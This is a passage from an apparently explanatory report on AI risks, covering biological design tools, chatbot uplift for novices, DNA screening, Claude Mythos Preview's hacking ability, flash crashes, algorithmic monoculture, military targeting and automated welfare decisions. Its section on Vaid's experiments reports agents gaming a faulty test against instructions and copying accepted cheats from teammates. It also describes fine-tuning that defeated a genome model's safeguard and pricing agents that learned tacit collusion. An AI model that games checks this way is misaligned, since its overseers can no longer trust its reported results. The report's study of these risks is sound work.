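MegaSyn could only propose molecules, so it was narrow by any definition and is good evidence that a narrow system can produce dangerous designs. It is weaker evidence that attacks became easier, because governments have known how to make nerve agents since the 1930s, and something other than a lack of designs has prevented most chemical attacks.

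### Biological design models

Newer tools do similar work with proteins and genomes. Bengio and colleagues describe a model that designed a substantially altered virus from scratch, the first AI design on the scale of a whole genome. The virus infects bacteria, not people. Many AI designs fail, so scientists still have to test them in a laboratory, but testing a batch of candidates is much faster than inventing them by hand.

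Most of these tools are easy to obtain. Many developers publish their models for anyone to download, though Google DeepMind gives only selected researchers access to AlphaProteo, its protein designer. According to one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, 23% of the highest-performing biological tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open. So about one in seven of the best tools had high potential for misuse and was fully open. Of the 375 tools in another survey, only 3% had any safeguards.

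One safeguard is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. The developers of Evo 2, a leading genome model, excluded viruses known to infect humans. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes a later study in which researchers overcame this safeguard by training the model further. Any open model has this weakness, because its developer cannot control what people do with their own copies. The review adds that developers and policymakers have not agreed on which abilities are the most dangerous, so even a developer willing to exclude data may not know what to leave out.

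Design tools have mostly helped people who already know biology, since a beginner would not know what to ask for or how to judge the result. This may be changing, as developers are adding chat interfaces to the tools and general-purpose agents can now operate some of them. Bengio and colleagues find little research on how much this helps people without training.

### How much general models help beginners

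A beginner would probably start with an ordinary chatbot. In the summer of 2025 the research group Active Site ran the largest public trial of how much chatbots help with real laboratory work (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Over eight weeks, 153 people with very little laboratory experience attempted tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless stand-in. About half could use the leading AI models as well as the internet, and the others had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

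So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. When they pooled the results from all the tasks, AI seemed to make success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. The group with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Both groups said YouTube had helped them most.

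AI made a much bigger difference to work that people could do at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of four tests, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had ample time. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices were not using them as effectively as they could. Nearly 90% of participants said safeguards gave them little trouble when they looked for sensitive information.

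Together, these studies seem to show that AI can teach the theory of biology but not the practical skills. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) offer another explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They reread the Active Site participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. On one task, only 29 of the 77 people with AI made their last attempt with a plan that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded, although the 29 may also have been the most careful in the laboratory. The 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions, so a repeat of the trial with current models could find a larger benefit.

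### Whether making and delivering a weapon remains the hard part

Many experts reply that information was never the main obstacle. An attacker also has to get equipment and controlled materials, make the agent without having an accident or being arrested, and deliver it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists in the 1990s, but its attempts at biological attack apparently killed nobody. Its 1995 nerve agent attack on the Tokyo subway killed about a dozen people, even though the subway carries millions a day.

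Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, object that people treat laboratory skill as one barrier when some of the abilities it includes are much harder to learn than others. Basic manual techniques take days to learn with a teacher, or weeks without one. It takes years to learn how to work out why an experiment failed when no manual covers the problem. They believe the basic skills could be enough for some kinds of misuse, and note that many students and amateurs acquire them. Most of those people learned openly and with help, which an attacker would not have. But the Active Site trial supports part of the objection, because more than half the participants in both groups taught themselves to grow human cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard.

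Automation could reduce the need for manual skill too. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn a written request into an experiment and run the equipment. People still built the laboratory, refilled its supplies and fixed some of its failures. It worked only with DNA and similar molecules, not living cells.

The reply is right that a design tool does little for a single unskilled attacker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the attacker has a 50% chance of finding a workable design, a 5% chance of making it and a 20% chance of delivering it. The attack succeeds one time in 200. A perfect design tool would raise this only to one in 100, and making the weapon would still be the biggest obstacle. If instead the chance of making it rose 1.4-fold, to 7%, the attack would succeed about one time in 143.

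These odds apply to a single attempt, though. If AI persuaded ten times as many people to try an attack, the expected number of successes would rise tenfold even if none of the steps became easier. The odds are also different for a government laboratory that can already make and deliver a weapon and may lack only a better design. Specialised design tools therefore help most when people are already dangerous, while chatbots could do more to increase the number of such people.

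### Screening orders for DNA

Many laboratories order synthetic DNA from specialised companies, which can check each order against a list of sequences from dangerous organisms and refuse those that match. AI threatens this check because it can redesign a harmful protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four screening programs that had recently been updated to deal with this problem. Two were already robust against the redesigned sequences, and upgraded versions of the other two did better. Screening has kept up so far, but Horvitz considers new approaches urgent because the design tools are still improving.

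Google DeepMind is developing one such approach. According to NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, its prototype adds a hidden watermark to AI-designed proteins without impairing their function, so a DNA company could recognise where a design came from. The watermark would help only with designs from tools that add it, and an attacker could choose a tool that doesn't.

The law has changed more slowly than software. The White House issued a new DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline in the president's order, and it takes full effect only in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that scientists with federal funding will have to buy from certified suppliers, who must check every customer and screen orders with software that a government agency has tested. The policy also covers machines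 that print DNA inside a laboratory. Institutions that break the rules could lose federal funding for up to five years. It does not cover private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money.

Two bills in Congress would extend screening to all DNA manufacturers. The bills have unusual support from the companies they would regulate. Leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter for mandatory screening in June, as did the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). A manufacturer that screens carefully competes with others that save money by not doing so, and a law would remove that disadvantage. Hopkins suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026) that American rules could also spread abroad without a treaty,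 because foreign suppliers would have to follow them to sell in the United States.

### Claude Mythos Preview

A cyberattack requires no laboratory or controlled materials, so better skill leads more directly to harm. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general sale because of its hacking ability. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could fix their software before others had an equally strong model.

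Anthropic had an interest in making its product sound powerful, and some observers suspected it of exaggerating. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on two separate skills that an attacker needs. The first is finding a flaw in a program, and the second is exploiting it, which means working out how to use the flaw to crash the program or take control of it.

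Epoch AI found a real jump in AI's ability to exploit software vulnerabilities. On its index of about fifteen tests, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. Some sceptics had pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about the same and had caused no disaster. But some of the comparisons between the two models used an earlier version of Mythos Preview, and others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

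The improvement in finding flaws was harder to establish. Among 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record rose to about 2.4 times its 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. However, Project Glasswing included up to $100 million of free use of Anthropic's models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. The maintainers of curl, a heavily tested program for transferring data, had already used several AI tools. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview mainly improves on them by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious.

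None of these tests shows how the model would do against a well-defended organisation. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the UK AI Security Institute reported a large improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. But the journalist Tom Quinn reports that the institute could not determine whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended systems. Since then, models from several companies have broken into real organisations during tests, so at least some ordinary defences are too weak.

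Restricting access gave defenders only a little extra time. In June, Anthropic made Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, generally available for sale, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model.

### When better tools favour the defender

Attackers and defenders can use the same model to search the same program, and the order matters a great deal. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and a model can find 80 of them. If the developer runs the model first and fixes those 80, an attacker with the same model will find few or no others. But an attacker with a different model that finds a random 80% of flaws would still find about 16 of the remaining 20. Early access therefore protects defenders best against attackers who use the same model or a weaker one.

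Finding flaws first helps defenders only if repairs reach users quickly. When a developer publishes a repair, attackers can study it to learn what was wrong and then attack anyone who has not installed it. A model that is very good at exploiting flaws shortens the time this takes. The same skill helps defenders confirm that a suspected flaw is real, but the advance that Epoch AI measured still puts a hospital that updates its computers twice a year at greater risk. Bengio and colleagues add that organisations in critical sectors, unlike criminals, hesitate to adopt AI tools without standard ways to check their quality.

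Software companies with early access were well placed to benefit. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported that Mythos Preview and similar models had done a year's worth of testing for weaknesses in under three weeks, according to Epoch AI. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw.

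Epoch AI expects that if models this good at hacking became widely available, developers and users would have to patch software much faster to prevent a big rise in successful attacks. Many factory machines and cheap household devices never get updates, so better tools mostly help the people attacking them.

A company can send a software fix to millions of computers overnight, but developing, testing and distributing a vaccine takes months at best. Defence against biological attacks therefore depends more on preparations that work against many diseases, such as better ventilation, broad antiviral drugs and monitoring for new infections.

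### What a rule allowing only narrow AI would leave in place

Transformer's prediction about systems that excel in one dangerous area fits biology better than hacking. MegaSyn and protein designers are specialised, but Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model. Hacking draws on programming, reasoning and the ability to carry out long plans, so any developer that improves those abilities for ordinary customers will probably make its model better at hacking too. The table shows how a rule that allowed only narrow AI would affect each kind of tool.

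| Tool | Type of system | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Drug or protein designer | Narrow | Stays legal |
| Chatbot that advises a beginner | General | Restricted |
| Agent that operates biological design tools | General model with narrow tools | Agent restricted, tools stay legal |
| Hacking model like Mythos Preview | General | Restricted, but a specialised version might stay legal |

The rule would mainly reduce the help that general models give to beginners and hackers, and would do very little about biological design tools. Aguirre's liability rules, for example, would exempt narrow or passive systems from the strictest treatment, and MegaSyn was both. MIRI's draft treaty would limit the computing power developers could use to train such tools, but the toxicity experiment ran on an old personal computer.

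The rule might also be easy to get around in computer security. A company could train a system only to find and exploit software flaws. This narrow system could not plan a holiday or diagnose an illness, but it could be nearly as dangerous as Mythos Preview. The history of language software suggests that it would be weaker than a general model, or that its developer would have to start from one. Even so, a regulator that judged systems by their breadth would have no reason to block the system.

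The rule could also hurt defenders. The companies in Project Glasswing used a general model to secure their software, and criminals could keep using open models downloaded before the rule took effect. A government restricting general AI would therefore need an exception for security work, as well as separate controls on narrow systems with dangerous abilities. It could require developers to test those systems for misuse and limit access to the most dangerous ones, as Google DeepMind already does with AlphaProteo. Screening DNA orders would help wherever the rule drew its line, since a supplier can refuse a dangerous sequence whether it came from a narrow tool, a general agent or a person working alone.

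## Automated systems that interact faster than people can intervene

Narrow systems can do damage without anyone misusing them, even when each one does exactly what its owner wanted. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used software to price the same biology book. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the rival's, and the other at 1.27 times. Each round of updates raised both prices by about 27%. At that rate, a $50 book would cost more than $20 million after 55 rounds. The actual price passed $23 million before the sellers corrected it.

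The prices changed about once a day, so the sellers had weeks to notice, and nobody had to buy the book. The same kind of loop is much more dangerous when it runs in seconds and other people's money or lives depend on it.

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a general account of such failures in 1984. He called a system tightly coupled if a change in one part quickly affects the others and there is little slack, such as spare time or stock, to absorb a mistake. A chemical plant is tightly coupled, because each stage feeds the next and operators can't easily stop halfway. Perrow argued that in a tightly coupled system that is too complicated for anyone to foresee how its parts will interact, small failures will sometimes combine into a serious accident however careful people are. Adding safety devices may not prevent this, because they too can interact with other parts. His theory doesn't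 predict how often accidents will happen, though, and some complicated, fast-moving systems, such as air traffic control, have excellent safety records.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

Share trading became more tightly coupled as computers replaced people on the trading floor. On 6 May 2010 American markets collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. Staff of two federal regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), took almost five months, until 30 September, to publish their findings (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*). The official timeline, quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010), begins with one large sale.

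A mutual fund company wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. The price of an E-Mini follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | The program starts selling. The first buyers include high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. |
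| 2:32 to 2:45 | The program sells about 35,000 contracts. Other traders buy cheap E-Minis and sell shares, which carries the fall into the stock market. |
| 2:45:28 | The E-Mini is down 5.1%. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. The exchange's software halts E-Mini trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The E-Mini steadies and then starts to rise. |
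| Until 3:00 | Many individual shares keep falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades go through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. |
| 3:08 | The E-Mini is nearly back to where it was before the fall. |

The 9% rule should have kept the sale small relative to the market, but it worked only if heavy trading meant there were plenty of buyers. High-frequency traders did not want to keep the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. The official report found that in one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. Volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times its level earlier that day. The rule let the program sell faster as volume rose, even though few new buyers had arrived.

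Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse, partly by taking the last contracts at the best price ahead of slower traders. American prosecutors later said that a British trader, Navinder Sarao, had contributed by deceptively placing large orders he meant to cancel. But most of the programs worked as their owners intended.

Nobody could have diagnosed the problem in the few minutes available. A five-second automatic halt helped end the fall in the E-Mini because it gave buyers time to return. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend using such pauses more often, with an orderly procedure for reopening. They also think crashes this brief probably do little harm to the market's ability to direct money where it is useful. People can control some very fast systems if they decide in advance when to stop them.

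### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital had no automatic stop on the program that sent its orders to the exchanges. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), Knight had just installed new software on seven of that program's eight servers, but a technician had missed the eighth. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The old code had once counted the shares traded for each customer's order and stopped when the order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter and did not retest the code. The new software reused the signal that had once switched on the old code.

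When the market opened, seven of Knight's eight servers worked correctly, but the eighth kept buying and selling for orders it had already filled. In 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and it eventually lost over $460 million. Other investors also traded at wrong prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

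Knight's staff tried to fix the fault while the program was still trading, but made it worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working. The old code then started running on those too.

Speed was only part of the problem. Between about 8:01 and the start of trading at 9:30, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic e-mails about the error, but nobody acted on them. The SEC adds that a second person checking the installation could have caught the missed server. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders.

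### What learning systems change

The programs of 2010 and 2012 followed fixed rules, so this kind of accident doesn't require anything close to AGI. Such accidents are harder to foresee with a learning system, because its owner can't read its rules in the code and its training data may contain few examples of market crises, which are rare.

A learning system may also change its behaviour in response to other systems. In a 2020 study, Emilio Calvano and colleagues simulated pricing programs that learned by trial and error. The programs came to charge more than competing firms normally would, and answered a rival's price cut with temporary cuts of their own. Nobody had instructed them to cooperate, and they could not communicate. A regulator who tested either program alone would probably have found nothing wrong.

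On the other hand, AI could notice what people miss. A language model that read all of Knight's internal messages might have flagged the 97 e-mails in time. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial regulators. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes the FSB's recent guidance as a move towards using AI for this kind of monitoring, because human oversight is reaching its limits.

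Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reports that the Financial Stability Board warned in June 2026 that increasingly autonomous AI could amplify risks to the financial system. Financial firms already use agents for fraud detection, customer service and back-office work. These jobs are less tightly coupled than trading, but agents are getting more freedom. The Asian Banker reports that JPMorgan planned to introduce agents in 2026 that could run for hours on their own, though the bank's chief analytics officer said that longer-running agents were not yet secure enough for corporate use.

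The FSB is also concerned that banks rely on the same few suppliers of models, data and computing. In a downturn, their systems might react in the same way and sell together, pushing prices down further. In August, Bailey (2026) warned in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* that markets were already vulnerable to a disorderly fall. Lai (2026) reports in *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* that the FSB published 12 recommended practices for using AI in October. But the June draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (FSB, 2026), states that the board's decisions are not binding, so national regulators would have to enforce them.

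These are warnings about crashes that learning systems could cause, not reports of crashes they have caused. Using AI to monitor these systems should make a crash less likely, unless the monitor runs on the same model as they do and misses the same mistakes.

### One flaw in many places

Suppose ten employers each use a program to screen job applicants, and each program wrongly rejects 5% of qualified people. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same qualified person is 0.05^10, or about one in ten trillion. About 40% of qualified applicants will be wrongly rejected at least once, but practically all of them will pass at least one screen.

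Suppose all ten employers use the same model in the same way, and it wrongly rejects 5% of qualified applicants. Out of a million qualified applicants, all ten employers would reject the same 50,000 and none of the others. Applicants would average half a wrong rejection each, the same as if the employers used different models with the same error rate, so a regulator who checked only each employer's error rate would see no difference.

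The programs don't have to be identical for this to matter. If a fifth of each employer's mistakes came from a common source, such as the same training data, all ten would still wrongly reject the same 1% of qualified people, or 10,000 out of a million. Similarly, in a financial market, ten funds that each sell heavily on 5% of days will almost never all sell at once if they decide independently, but will do so about once a month if they follow one model.

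Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with a field of identical crops that one disease can destroy. In 2021 Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that it can hurt employers too. In their model, two employers hire in turn from the same group of applicants, and a shared program ranks people more accurately than either employer's own staff. But the two can end up with worse hires overall if both use the program. The first employer takes the top-ranked applicant, and the second gets no new information because it uses the same list, with the same mistakes. Its own staff, though less accurate on average, might have spotted someone the program had underrated.

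Real systems do share mistakes, though far from all of them. In 2023 Connor Toups, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues examined commercial services that process speech, images and text, and found that all the services failed on the same input more often than they would if their mistakes were independent. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one collection of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Buying from several suppliers may therefore protect against shared flaws less than it seems to, and that protection may weaken as models improve.

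The models don't cause all of this overlap. A mumbled recording is hard for any system or person to understand. Human recruiters also share prejudices, so ten independent screeners are an unrealistically high standard. Sharing a model can even help some applicants. In a 2024 mathematical model, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg found that a common ranking gave more applicants their first choice than independent screening did, and reduced the advantage of people who could send many applications. But it also selected weaker applicants under ordinary assumptions about error.

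Employers rarely publish whom they reject, so nobody knows how many people a shared hiring model has kept out of an entire occupation. The effect should be worst where applicants have nowhere else to apply, such as when a public agency uses one faulty system for a whole country.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Systems that start out behaving well can also pick up a fault from one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with agents built on six leading models. The experiments used 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it took part in.

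Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, so every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test, and told agents to stop and report any task they could not complete as specified. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated anyway. Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' submissions, which an automatic check labelled as accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of the agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced most of the increase to one sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

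Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In a controlled version with an older model, GPT-4.1, adding one accepted cheat to the record raised cheating from 9% to 86%. Rejecting cheats was only a partial remedy. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw these cheats in the record also cheated.

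Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, this time without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% of agents to 30% within three further rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This difference may be partly because some problems were easier to cheat on, which would affect neighbours alike. The experiments that changed only the record are better evidence that agents copied one another.

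Warnings worked much better before a cheat had been accepted than after. When an honest agent warned the team about a cheat that had no label, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when the cheat was already recorded as accepted. An automatic check can approve work at once, so a warning from a person who reads the results an hour later would come too late to help much. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater worked somewhat better, cutting copying from 96% to 68%.

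Cheating did not always spread. On a second problem in the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

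Similar things have happened when nobody planted a cheat. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that reused fraudulent mathematical proofs they found in a shared library, which had stored every proof that an automatic checker accepted. In another case, agents found a message board with tips for cheating, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that they had probably been looking for ways to cheat already.

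All of Vaid's agents ran on general models, but their use was narrow because each did one bounded programming job. An insurer's claims agents could pick up a bad habit in the same way if they shared a log of payments that an automatic check had approved. A protein-structure predictor wouldn't have this problem, because it doesn't read other systems' work. Keeping AI to specialised jobs would therefore not prevent the problem if the systems were general models with a shared memory. Separate logs would help, as would hidden tests, since agents can't tailor their code to tests they can't see.

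### Targets and warnings in war

Armies have a strong reason to act before people finish checking, because delay may let the enemy escape or strike first. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and the website Local Call reported, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The system scored people by how closely their data resembled that of known militants. Officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was male. They said the army had earlier checked a sample and found errors in about 10% of cases.

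At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If the error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 names would be mistakes. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts examined each target independently. If the officers' account is accurate, the process met a formal requirement for human approval but left officers hardly any time to use their judgement.

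American forces have also used narrow AI in targeting. A US military official told Bloomberg in 2024 that image-recognition software had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria that February, and that people checked its suggestions. Checking is practical for a few dozen planned strikes. It would be much harder if two armies had automated weapons that responded to each other's movements, since one misread radar signal could start both sides firing before any officer understood what was happening. No institution can pause both sides of a battle the way the exchange could halt trading for all buyers and sellers during the 2010 flash crash.

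#### Nuclear deterrence

A country's nuclear weapons deter an attack as long as enough of them would survive a first strike for the country to retaliate. Missiles on trucks and submarines survive mainly because an enemy can't find them. AI that searches satellite images or underwater recordings could make them easier to find. Suppose an attacker has to find all ten of a country's hidden mobile launchers, and the searches are independent. If the attacker has a 50% chance of finding each launcher, its chance of finding all ten is about 0.1%. If the chance for each launcher rises to 90%, the chance of finding all ten is about 35%, and at 99% it is about 90%. Deterrence could therefore seem secure for years while detection improved, and then weaken quickly.

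An attacker would still have to destroy all the launchers within minutes, and the defender could move them or build decoys. Even one surviving missile could destroy a city, which should make any leader hesitate even with a 90% chance of success. But in a 2018 report for RAND, Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn pointed out that beliefs about AI could be dangerous even if the technology didn't work. A country that thought its rival could find its launchers might prepare to fire its missiles at the first warning.

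Warnings of nuclear attack are often wrong. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved many more. The system had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as launches. Most alarms from even a very accurate system would be false, because attacks are so rare. If the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million and the system gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand, about one alarm in a thousand will be real. Developers also have no recordings of a real nuclear attack to use in training or testing such a system.

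Better information can also calm a crisis. In November 1979, American computers showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers checked the satellite and radar data, found no missiles and stood down within minutes. AI could do such checks faster and combine more kinds of evidence. If it cut the analysis from six minutes to one, a leader would have five more minutes to decide. Much depends on whether governments use that time to think or plan to fire back sooner. Satellites that reveal preparations for war can also show that a rival isn't making any, which is one reason arms-control treaties have relied on them.

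In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement did not limit narrow systems that search for launchers or identify attacks, so a leader could still base that decision on a false alarm.

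## Public decisions, jobs and skills under partial automation

A decision about a welfare benefit usually takes weeks, so officials have much more time to correct a mistake than a trader or a radar operator has. Automated decisions can still do great harm, because a government may apply one system to millions of people.

### How a small error rate harms many people

Suppose ten million people claim a benefit and one in 1,000 of them commits fraud. A system catches 99% of the fraudsters but also flags 1% of the honest claimants.

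| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,900 | 99,900 | 109,800 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 9,890,100 | 9,890,200 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,990,000 | 10,000,000 |

Only about 9% of the people the fraud-detection system flags are guilty, even though it classifies about 99% of all claimants correctly. As with warnings of nuclear attack, most alarms are false because real cases are so rare. Catching every fraudster would raise the guilty share only to 9.1%, while cutting the share of innocent claimants flagged from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to about 50%.

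Officials who wrongly suspected 1% of honest people would do just as much harm per case as an automated system with that error rate. But with time for only 20,000 checks a year, they would wrongly suspect about 200 people. Automation lets the department check everybody, which raises the number to nearly 100,000 at the same error rate.

A flag does little damage if somebody investigates before the department acts on it. If staff reviewed every flagged case independently and were as accurate as the system, they would clear all but 999 of the honest people flagged, and 91% of those they still suspected would be guilty. At two hours a case, the reviews would take about 130 full-time employees, which an agency serving ten million people could afford. The review must be independent because staff who assume the system is right add nothing, and staff who rely on the same faulty records will repeat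 its mistakes, much as employers who share one hiring model all make the same mistakes.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In 2013 the Dutch tax authority began using a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefit for how likely they were to contain errors. Staff checked the applications with the highest scores. The Dutch Data Protection Authority reported in 2020 that the model had taken into account whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen, and found this unlawful and discriminatory. According to a 2021 report by Amnesty International, the staff who checked an application had no information about why the model had picked it.

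A parliamentary committee published the main inquiry, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020. It found that officials had treated whole groups of parents as suspected fraudsters without looking properly at each case. Parents who could not account for a small part of their childcare costs had to repay all the benefit they had received for the year, which could come to tens of thousands of euros. The committee blamed ministers, the tax authority, the parliament that had passed such a strict law, and the courts that had upheld the harsh reading of it for years. The government resigned in January 2021, and tens of thousands of parents have since qualified for compensation.

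The 9% in the example can't be applied to this case, because nobody has established how many of the accused parents had committed fraud. But officials made the same mistake of treating a reason for suspicion as near proof. The model was also only one source of suspicion. Some of the worst investigations began when officials stopped payments to all the customers of one childminding agency, a group that people, not the model, had chosen.

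### Robodebt

Under the Robodebt scheme, from 2015 to 2019, the Australian government compared the earnings that people on benefits had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two didn't match and the person supplied no further evidence, the government divided the annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and demanded repayment of any apparent overpayment.

Suppose, under invented benefit rules, that a student earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then stops working and receives A$600 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight. Averaging the income over the whole year makes it look as though the student earned A$1,000 every fortnight, which would have cut the benefit by A$400. Over 13 fortnights this creates a debt of A$5,200, although the student reported everything correctly.

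This error systematically affected people whose income varied during the year, and many people claim benefits because their income has dropped. Staff had previously done much of the checking with employers, but Robodebt left recipients to find payslips from jobs they had held years before. Reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

In July 2023 a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way was probably unlawful. The judge who approved a settlement with the victims in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it.

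#### Whether these cases count against AI

Robodebt used simple division rather than AI, and it went ahead because officials disregarded legal advice and made people prove they did not owe money. It is therefore evidence against the institution rather than the technology. The Dutch case involved a learning model, but a more accurate model would not have changed the rule that made parents repay everything over a small discrepancy. Both governments could have done the same harm with clerks, but more slowly, which would have given complaints more time to reach somebody who could stop it.

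A learning model can make such an institution harder to challenge. An Australian with old payslips could show that the averaging was wrong, but a Dutch parent could not see the risk score or dispute it. A current language model, however, could read the payslips and calculate what each person earned each fortnight, which would have prevented many of the false debts.

Partial automation is risky here because accusing people is easier to automate than investigating them. A department that automates only the accusations and hires no more investigators will create a backlog, and it may clear it by presuming guilt. More capable AI could also help with the investigations, but only if the department wanted to find out who was innocent.

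### What happens to skills

Human review also depends on reviewers who can do the work themselves. The best-known evidence that AI may weaken this ability comes from a study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues published it in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in August 2025.

At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the live video during colonoscopies. Their doctors then did some colonoscopies with the AI and some without it. A study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of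 648 patients afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

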